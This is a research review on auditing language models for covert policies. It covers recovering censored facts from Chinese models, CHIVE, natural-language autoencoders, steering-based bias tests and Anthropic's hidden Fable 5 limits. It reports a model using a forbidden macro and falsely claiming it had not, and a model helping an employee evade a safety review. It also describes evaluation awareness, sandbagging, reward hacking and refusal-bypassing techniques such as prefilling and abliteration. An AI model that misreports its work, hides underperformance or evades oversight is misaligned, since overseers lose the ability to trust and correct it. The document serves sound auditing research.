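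An investigator agent did much better on Falun Gong, but it already knew the facts and could keep asking until the model admitted them. In three of five runs, its conclusions relied heavily on this prior knowledge. The group therefore looked for an event too recent for the agent to have learnt about, and found one suitable fact. In November 2024 a man drove a car into a crowd in the city of Zhuhai and killed 35 people, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 tended to deny or obscure this.

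A human investigator got Kimi to describe the attack but not what happened to the attacker, and wrongly concluded that the model did not have this information. An agent later used prefilling to get the same model to reveal that China had executed him, which showed that the model had been concealing it. Agents found the task hardest when they had to discover the attack themselves. A logit lens did not help, though the researchers tried it only briefly.

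### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

Casademunt and colleagues built a larger test in March 2026. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, COVID-19 and Xi Jinping. Qwen3 32B answered each question five times, and another model scored the answers from 0 for false to 100 for correct, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, ten for development and 90 for the test.

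This scoring favoured questions that drew false answers over questions the model always refused. Casademunt and colleagues wanted to study honesty, and questions that a model always refuses mainly test whether someone can get past the refusal. The 90 questions therefore overstate how often Qwen3 gives false answers about Chinese politics in general.

To build the answer key, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects, answer each question 20 times. They extracted the factual claims from its answers, merged near-duplicates and had Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This left more than 1,500 reference facts, some of which could be wrong if both models made the same error. For example, one fact for a question about Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008 is that he was one of the main drafters of Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform.

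The tests covered Qwen3 32B and a smaller model, Qwen3 VL 8B Thinking, and used two measures. In the chat measure, a judge scored each reply's honesty, based on accuracy and completeness, and checked which reference facts the reply stated or contradicted. The interrogation measure pooled ten replies to the same question, as an auditor could by asking repeatedly, and classified each fact as stated, contradicted or never mentioned.

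### Which techniques recovered the facts

Few-shot prompting puts earlier exchanges before the sensitive question, in this case 16 general-knowledge questions that the model had answered truthfully. Completion without a chat template places the question inside an ordinary document, and is a form of the text completion used on AuditBench. For honesty fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's last answer was honest and the assistant tells the truth. None of these conversations concerned the censored subjects.

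Two other techniques change the activations h while the model writes:

steering: h′ = h + αv

abliteration: h′ = h − (h · r)r

In steering, v is the average difference between activations on honest and dishonest examples, and α sets the steering strength. In abliteration, r is a vector of length 1 associated with refusing, and the formula removes the part of h along r.

The table shows the share of reference facts that the models stated in Casademunt and colleagues' tests. The techniques are ordered by their interrogation result on the smaller model.

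| Technique | Qwen3 32B, one reply | Qwen3 32B, ten replies | Qwen3 VL 8B, one reply | Qwen3 VL 8B, ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty fine-tuning | 55.4% | 77.3% | 52.3% | 73.2% |
| Completion without a chat template | 53.5% | 85.1% | 29.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot prompting | 72.3% | 85.9% | 33.7% | 49.7% |
| Abliteration | 61.2% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 42.5% |
| Steering | 61.8% | 84.9% | 23.0% | 39.5% |
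| Prefilling the assistant's reply | 52.3% | 77.4% | 21.5% | 36.7% |
| Instruction to be honest | 57.2% | 76.1% | 17.3% | 26.9% |
| None | 44.9% | 68.8% | 14.1% | 26.5% |
| Sampling the user's turn | 46.6% | 53.6% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Repeating the question worked well on the larger model, where more than two thirds of the facts appeared in at least one of ten ordinary replies. It did little for the smaller model, but honesty fine-tuning raised that model's share from 26.5% to 73.2%. The training conversations contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the recovered facts must already have been in the model.

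Methods that recovered more facts did not always reduce false claims. On the larger model, completion without a chat template cut the share of replies with a false claim from 36.6% to 16.9%, and few-shot prompting cut it to 20.7%. On the smaller model, few-shot prompting raised the share slightly, from 45.4% to 48.4%, and abliteration raised it to 57.8%. Abliteration almost eliminated refusals, but many of the answers that replaced them were wrong.

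In several replies about the treatment of Liu Xiaobo's family, Qwen3 32B correctly described surveillance and house arrest but gave his wife, Liu Xia, a made-up name. An auditor who did not know the case could not easily tell which details were invented.

#### Sparse autoencoders

Casademunt and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, which may have worked in Anthropic's auditing game just by finding relevant texts. To rule this out, the researchers added no material on censored subjects to the autoencoder's training data, and excluded texts containing keywords about sensitive Chinese subjects when they wrote descriptions of its features.

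A few features seemed to add information. One associated with handing out leaflets was active on a question about how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise campaigns, which do include leafleting. But most features only reflected words already in the model's context. The researchers found no evidence that the method worked and left it out of their main results, though they do not rule it out for future models.

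#### Larger models

The two best black-box techniques, completion and few-shot prompting, also worked on three much larger models. Over ten replies, DeepSeek-R1 stated 26.1% of the facts by default, 86.7% with completion and 92.0% with few-shot prompting. The figures were 41.3%, 91.7% and 87.4% for MiniMax-M2.5, and 39.5%, 80.5% and 67.2% for Qwen3.5 397B. More capable models were therefore no better protected against these techniques, at least on this subject.

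Some Chinese models are unsuitable for these tests. Casademunt and colleagues found that models from the GLM, MiMo and Kimi families already scored high for honesty on their questions, although Kimi showed some signs of censorship. Kimi K2's evasions about Zhuhai suggest that a developer's policy may cover recent events missing from a list of famous historical subjects.

### Honesty or weaker suppression

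Casademunt and colleagues found that few-shot prompting raised the honesty score noticeably even when they filled the conversation with random chat instead of truthful answers, so examples of honesty may not explain the whole effect. The censorship training may have covered mostly single questions, which would make it less effective later in a conversation. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and was smaller at 32, which also suggests that each further example does not simply make the model more honest.

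DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests another possibility, which is that the earlier questions changed what the model inferred about the user. It often noted that the user had asked a wide range of factual questions, and in one case it concluded from this that the user was inquisitive and had no strong ideological bias. It then gave a detailed account of the arguments over China's removal of presidential term limits.

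Fine-tuning raises a similar doubt, because training on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers not focused on honesty, also made the Qwen models more truthful. Any further training may partly undo the censorship, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with ones written by DeepSeek. The Qwen models may therefore have picked up tendencies from the Western model that wrote the original answers. The dedicated honesty data worked better than either version of Alpaca, so its content probably matters too.

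An auditor who only wants the facts about Tiananmen doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but the answer matters a great deal for other kinds of secret. A method that weakens shallow training may fail on a model that conceals information as part of pursuing a goal. It is uncertain how shallow the censorship is, because the developers have not published their methods, but an experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows that very little training can be enough. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores barely fell.

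That experiment also weakens the claim that censored models avoid the artefacts of narrow fine-tuning. If a developer added the policy with a small, uniform set of examples, the censored model could resemble a researcher's model organism. In Naseh and colleagues' model, the censorship spread to other sensitive Chinese subjects, and the model began to skip its reasoning on unrelated science questions. An auditor might find such side effects before finding the policy.

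### How a censored model can judge its own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues then tested whether a false answer could be recognised without an answer key. In the simplest method, they showed the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In a second method, they continued the original conversation and asked the model whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. They also trained a linear probe, much as Taylor's blue team had, on true statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate.

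They labelled a reply truthful if it had an honesty score above 50, stated more than half the reference facts and contradicted none of them. They labelled it untruthful if it scored 50 or less and stated at most half the facts. They excluded replies that met neither definition. The table shows how often each method flagged truthful and untruthful replies.

| Method | Qwen3 32B, untruthful | Qwen3 32B, truthful | Qwen3 VL 8B, untruthful | Qwen3 VL 8B, truthful |
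|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement by uncensored GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| The model judges the answer as another's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| The model is asked to confess | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Linear probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |

A good detector flags untruthful replies and leaves truthful ones alone. Balanced accuracy combines the two:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of untruthful replies flagged + share of truthful replies not flagged)

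By this measure, Qwen3 32B judged its own answers almost as well as the uncensored model did (86.3% against 91.8%). The smaller model scored 83.2% against 96.3%, but it gave so few truthful replies that its false-alarm rate is uncertain. When asked to confess, it did so more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

Self-judgement probably works because the developers trained the models on how to answer sensitive questions but not on how to grade answers to them. A grader only has to reply "yes" or "no", without stating any forbidden fact. Asking for a confession, by contrast, keeps the model in the conversation where it has just given the official version.

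*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise people. But when asked to classify such criticism instead of responding to it, the three models that completed the task labelled it correctly as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time.

However, good grading does not prove that a model knows what happened. The question also asked about bias and evasion, and the official version has a recognisable style, so a model could flag much of the propaganda by its tone alone. Models given the completion task had clearly learnt what a censored answer looks like, because they sometimes went on to write further censored questions, each with an official answer and a franker one.

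Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent the truth of what they censor, but the probes may have been detecting some feature of censored replies other than falsehood. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the probes distinguished true answers from false ones with an AUROC of only 60.6% for the larger model and 52.7% for the smaller, where guessing would give 50%.

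### Comparison with models trained to keep a secret

Bartosz Cywiński, who co-led the censorship study, had earlier led *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the study with the Taboo model. That study trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The Taboo model gives hints about its secret word, and another model writes as though the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's sex.

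Letting the model write the user's turn worked on those secret-keeping models, but on both Qwen models it recovered fewer facts over ten replies than ordinary questioning did. The smaller model usually stopped after a few words. The larger one often finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was as censored as before.

The kind of secret probably explains much of the difference. A model that assumes its user is a woman is likely to write as a woman when it plays the user. Similarly, AuditBench's model that favoured Anthropic researchers invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed its bias. The technique reveals what a model expects of its users, and a user who asks about Tiananmen does not normally supply the answer.

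Prefilling the assistant's reply was among the most effective methods on the secret-keepers, but it brought only a modest gain on the Qwen models. Yet in the study by Naseh and colleagues, prefilling R1's reasoning had overcome nearly all its censorship. The two studies used different models and prefills, and they measured different things. Naseh and colleagues checked whether R1 broke out of its stock response, while Casademunt and colleagues counted the facts in each answer, and a model can abandon its stock response but still leave out most of what happened.

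The auditor's task also differs between the two kinds of test. The Taboo model hides one secret word, so a guess is either right or wrong. A censored model suppresses many facts but reveals some of them in ordinary conversation, mixed with official claims and its own mistakes. An auditor can get answers from it fairly easily, but then has to work out which parts are true.

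## Interpretability tools on behaviours nobody implanted

Released models do many odd things that nobody planned, such as misreading a line of code or answering an English question in Russian. These natural behaviours lack the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves, so researchers can use them to check whether white-box tools work on anything besides implanted behaviours. Most of them are not covert policies, though. A model that misreads code, for example, is making a mistake rather than concealing the right answer.

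### Finding a behaviour and its cause

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues introduced CHIVE, an automated method that looks for unexpected behaviours and then edits the prompt to find out what causes them. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag any unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. Claude also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
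3. Have an agent edit the prompt, collect 30 new responses and measure how much the rate of the behaviour has changed. The agent tries 10 to 15 edits, some to confirm its explanation and others to rule out alternatives.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the explanation, and keep only those that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum, which takes two parameters, max and min, picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, and adds min. With the values 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only one of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper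 and lower, also triggered it, while multiplier and offset did not. Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

In one of the more serious behaviours, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. The agent traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The measured effect of each edit is more reliable, since anyone with access to the model can repeat the experiment. CHIVE thus provides known answers about a released model without anyone implanting a behaviour in it.

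### Predicting what an edit will do

The researchers used these answers to test three white-box tools. They turned each investigation into up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. They left out edits with effects in between, because random variation could easily have moved those effects across the 30-point threshold. Renaming Gemma's parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counted as true. The false claims were plausible too, because the investigating agent had thought each of those edits worth trying.

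A second agent, the predictor, read the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the last of these, which has two parts. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. If ĥ is the reconstructor's attempt and h̄ is the average activation, the quality of the reconstruction is

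1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

which is 0 if the reconstructor only ever returns the average and 1 if it is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. An auditor reads the text in the middle. Unlike an activation oracle, the tool needs no question from the auditor, so it can bring up something the auditor hadn't thought to ask about. But training does not directly reward the text for being true.

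The table gives the AUROC of each predictor on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would give 50%.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| Also an activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| Also a natural-language autoencoder | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

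None of the tools improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini much worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no improvement on Qwen3 8B or on a reasoning model, and varying the number of tool calls made no real difference. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool, but it found none.

#### Why the tools added nothing

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. Given the natural-language autoencoder's output, the predictor changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

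The autoencoder's descriptions were sometimes useful evidence. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added a reminder that a chatbot must answer in natural language. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder would not help.

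In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch. The user had named no channel, and Gemma chose "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor treated the default setting as irrelevant. Without the descriptions, it had identified that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt.

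The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature to be edited and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. A judge found the link stated explicitly for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but most of what they contained was already in the text, and adding them to a prediction based only on the conversation raised its AUROC by just 0.1 percentage points.

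Karvonen and colleagues think similar tools had helped with implanted behaviours because narrow fine-tuning puts something into the activations that does not belong in the conversation. An auditor of the Taboo model can find the secret word by looking at the concepts active just before the reply and picking out the one nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, where the auditor can already see it among many other possible causes.

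Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study gives some support to this account. They trained a natural-language autoencoder on the chocolate-loving version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using only general text. With it, an agent could work out that the model was exploiting known errors in reward models, even without access to the training data. When the model added chocolate to a recipe, the autoencoder's descriptions included references to "known reward model biases", and some named the invented Oxford study from which the model had learnt about them. A reader would have no reason to expect these references from the recipe request alone. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect the model's odd behaviours, and did not significantly increase the number it found.

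But that agent had to find one hidden cause, while the predictor had to judge the effects of hundreds of specific edits, which could explain some of the difference in results. A more informative test would give one agent the same prediction task on a model organism and on the model it came from.

#### Limits of the test

Karvonen and colleagues let tools read activations but not change them. The correct answer is the result of an intervention, so a predictor that could steer the model might have come close to running the experiment. The restriction is fair for comparing explanations, but it excludes steering and every other method that works by changing the model. Nobody knows the highest score a read-only tool could have reached, because some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit.

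Karvonen and colleagues kept behaviours with a concrete cause that someone could isolate by changing one thing in the prompt. They acknowledge that an auditor doesn't need an interpretability tool for such behaviours, because editing the prompt reveals the cause. They regard the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. If a tool fails on the easier questions, that is a bad sign for the harder ones, though it might still detect a suspicion that appears nowhere in the text.

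Nobody had trained these models to conceal the behaviours either, so the conversation was a strong source of evidence, and a tool could help only by adding to it. When a model withholds information or gives a false reason for its answer, the conversation reveals less, and activations could be more useful. The negative result is good evidence that current read-only tools add little to explanations of ordinary, visible behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about a policy that the model or its developer hides.

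CHIVE may be more useful against covert policies than the tools it tested. If a model gives false answers about one protest but not about others, changing the name of the protest should expose the difference. Noticing the behaviour would be harder, because the screening step flags only what looks odd to a reader, and an answer that is slightly worse than usual may not look odd.

A model might also help an auditor by explaining its own behaviour better than an outsider can. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model learnt to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the experiment found no sign that either had special access to its own workings.

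### Steering a model to test for bias

An earlier audit, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026), measured how much a model's decisions depend on gender or race, using the kind of intervention that CHIVE's test rules out. It tested small open-weight models on four simulated tasks: criminal verdicts, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions.

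A common black-box test for gender bias in credit scoring changes "male" to "female" in an applicant's profile and compares the results. Cyberey and colleagues left gender out of the profile and changed it inside the model. They first used sentences full of gender stereotypes to find a direction v in the activations that runs from masculine to feminine. For each applicant they then replaced the activation h with

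h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and h₀ is the average activation on neutral texts. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any sign of gender the model has picked up from the rest of the profile. The researchers then varied λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) and fitted a straight line to the model's predictions. The slope is the bias score, which should be near zero if the predictions don't depend on gender.

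The table compares this score with two black-box tests by Cyberey and colleagues. A negative number means the model was more likely to call a man a bad credit risk.

| Model | Steering | Stated gender | First names used almost only for one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.66 | 1.10 | −1.84 |

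On Llama, stating the applicant's gender made almost no difference, but steering suggested a substantial bias against men. The researchers checked this by adding first names, chosen using American birth records, to the profiles. With the most strongly gendered names, a black-box test found nearly as much bias as steering had. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the test with names found bias in the same direction as steering, while the test with stated gender had found it in the opposite direction.

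This is a success for a white-box method on models that nobody had altered to test auditors. A black-box auditor who thought of using names would also have found the bias, though the choice of names mattered a lot. When the researchers included names that were only 90% male or female, Llama's score shrank to −1.26. The sizes of the scores are only roughly comparable, because the steering score is a slope and the others are differences between two groups.

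The results for criminal verdicts are less secure. Saul 7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often than speakers of mainstream American English. Steering gave a score of 19.7 in the same direction, but a second steering vector, made from different texts, gave only 4.6. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the model convicted Black speakers 14.7 points less often. Cyberey and colleagues ran no test like the one with names to settle which result was closer to the truth. On admissions and medical questions, both steering and the black-box tests mostly found little bias, so steering does not seem to produce high scores on every task.

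The two studies are compatible. Cyberey and colleagues chose in advance to look for gender and race and measured how much each mattered, while CHIVE's predictor had to judge many kinds of possible causes without changing anything. An undisclosed bias in lending is also closer to a covert policy than a mistake about code is, even if no developer intended the bias. The steering method may therefore suit an auditor who has the model's weights and already suspects a particular kind of unequal treatment.

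### What developers have found in their own models

White-box tools are most likely to prove useful in developers' own audits, because developers have the weights, the training data and a reason to investigate. The clearest published example comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural-language autoencoder and found that the model represented the user as Russian, despite the English prompt, long before it replied. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the autoencoder's descriptions of the text before that word already referred to Russian, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

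This made them suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for training and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples of this.

Karvonen and colleagues later questioned how much the tool had contributed. They took this case and three others from the same paper, described only the behaviour, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause. For every case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Someone still has to decide which guess is right, and in the Russian case the deciding evidence came from the training data.

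#### Thoughts that the model does not write down

Other findings concern reasoning that appears nowhere in the output. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are short stored programs. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. The natural-language autoencoder described the line as a way to mislead a grader. This looks much more like the deception auditors worry about than Gemma's mistakes do. A careful reader of the script could have caught the false statement but would have had to guess the reason for it.

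Anthropic has also looked for signs that a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of many Opus 4.6 transcripts and checked whether any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. On ten of 16 evaluations, at least one description did so in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. The same happened in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away.

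The measure can miss a lot. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens. They could check this only for statements about the text, since there is no ground-truth record of what a model was thinking.

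A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change an audit's result. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, and the model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%. The intervention could have caused some of that misbehaviour by disturbing the model in other ways, but an audit that relied on the original score might have been too reassuring.

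#### Wrong answers for suspicious users

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports the finding in a production model that is closest to a covert policy. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence to each of the same questions suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

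The researchers traced part of the cause to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. Features that detect harm interacted with features for refusal and drew attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

Anthropic presents this as preliminary work, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. But it is a rare case in which researchers used white-box tools to explain why a production model withheld correct answers, and confirmed the explanation by reversing the behaviour. They did not use the tools to discover the behaviour, since they already knew which sentence triggered the wrong answers and had the right answers to compare them with.

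White-box tools seem better suited to recognising a known problem than to finding an unknown one. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect the signal as the model works. Building such a probe requires examples of the behaviour, which an auditor looking for an undisclosed policy may not have.

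#### Anthropic's December 2026 change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks fully. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited the work on Sonnet 4.5 as one of his influences.

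Anthropic made this change partly because reading outputs may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and those investigations often depend on the model's internal reasoning when it acted.

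## The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Most of the policies and behaviours examined so far were in the trained model itself. Anthropic instead applied its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 from outside the model, while it was answering.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic described the limits in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card it published on 9 June 2026. It has since replaced that text, but a forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), quotes the original in full. The limits covered "requests targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic's examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) or infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning.

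Fable 5 also had safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train another model on its outputs. When a request triggered one of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Fable 5 still answered requests about frontier development, but the user received no notice. Anthropic listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning only as examples of how it weakened these answers, so it is unclear which it used. It did not state how much worse the answers became.

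Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the launch announcement, it listed the three visible safeguards and promised to inform users whenever one was triggered, but did not mention the fourth.

### Why Anthropic limited the model and hid it

Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban mainly restrains people who intend to obey it. Anthropic argued that a technical limit would also restrain those most willing to break the terms.

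None of this explains the secrecy, which Anthropic justified only in a later statement that Willison quotes. People can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, and that takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, which it said allowed a quick release "with very few false positives". Outsiders could not check the claim about false positives, because users who don't know they have triggered a safeguard cannot report the mistake. The argument also seems to support hidden limits on cybersecurity requests, but Anthropic had made those limits visible.

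### The objections

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. The frontier would keep advancing, and one company would have more of the power. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, was most concerned in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* about the small group of users who help spread and understand AI outside the leading companies. He considers their work crucial to keeping the technology safe.

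The secrecy drew a separate complaint because a researcher who got a poor answer from Fable 5 could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the reply. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, safety researchers were very hesitant to use the model because much of their work, such as interpretability, is close to frontier development. The limits may have affected only 0.03% of traffic, but far more users had reason to wonder whether their answers had been weakened. Anthropic could also have widened the limits later without anyone outside the company noticing.

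The post compares the case to scheming, in which a model appears helpful while secretly pursuing its own aim. Fable 5 also appeared helpful while quietly underperforming, but the aim was Anthropic's and the model's alignment had not failed. To a user, this would look much like the sandbagging that Taylor's blue team tried to detect.

### The reversal and its cost

Anthropic announced the reversal on 10 June, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. In its own apps, Anthropic now sends requests that trigger the safeguard to Opus 4.8 and tells the user which model answered. On the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, Anthropic blocks these requests by default and returns a reason.

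When it made the change, Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. In the revised card, the company explains that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would improve precision later. One commenter on the forum post reported being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said that the quality of the work was high and that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice.

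Anthropic kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. Howard proposed that the company with the best model stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it (Fortune, 2026).

### What an audit of the weights would have missed

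Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted model Mythos 5, and Anthropic added the limits in the serving system. An auditor with only the weights could have correctly shown that the model was able to build a good pretraining pipeline and willing to help with one, but both findings would have been misleading about the service.

Anthropic's own alignment assessment had this gap. The main behavioural audit covered about 2,900 investigations of "the bare Mythos 5 model", without Fable 5's added safeguards. It scored the model on deceiving users, leaving out important facts and failing to admit lazy work. Mythos 5 generally did as well as recent Claude models or better, but those scores could not reveal a limit that was absent from the test. Anthropic also ran about 440 investigations per model with safeguards switched on. It designed these to elicit misuse and scored them for misuse, so they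 didn't test for deliberately weakened help either.

In the card, Anthropic also assessed whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers, and judged this unlikely because it had found no sign of consistent goals that would lead the model to do so. That judgment about the model can be correct even though the company was deliberately making it less useful for some of the same research.

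An audit of the service would need different evidence for each of the named methods:

- **Prompt modification** would show up in a comparison of what the user sent with what the model received.
- **A steering vector** would be found in the server's settings, or in activations recorded while the limit was active.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** would leave extra weights, which the auditor would need along with a record of when the server used them.

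In every case, the auditor would also need the classifier's decisions, to know which requests to examine.

Early prototypes of the limits caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, which Anthropic treated as possible signs of distress. The company reports that the version it launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the limits. An auditor might have detected an early prototype from the reasoning failures, but probably not the launched version.

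### How many requests a black-box audit would need

An outside auditor without access to the serving system would have had to find the limits from the answers alone. Suppose the auditor could draw requests at random from all of Fable 5's traffic, 0.03% of which was affected. The chance that a sample of n requests includes at least one affected request is 1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%,

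n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,985

so the auditor would need about 10,000 requests. That would make it likely that the sample included one weakened answer, but the auditor would still have to recognise it.

Random sampling is a poor method here. Outsiders can't sample other people's traffic, and Anthropic expected the affected requests to come from very few organisations, so most auditors' own everyday requests would probably have included none. An auditor who suspected limits on AI development could have sent only requests on that subject. If half of those requests triggered the limits, five of them would have had about a 97% chance of triggering the limits at least once. An auditor who had the published description of the policy would therefore have needed much less searching.

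The harder task is to show that the answers are worse. Suppose the unrestricted model succeeds on 80% of a set of tasks and the limited one on 70%. These figures are invented, since Anthropic published none. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A standard approximation gives the number of trials for each model:

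n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

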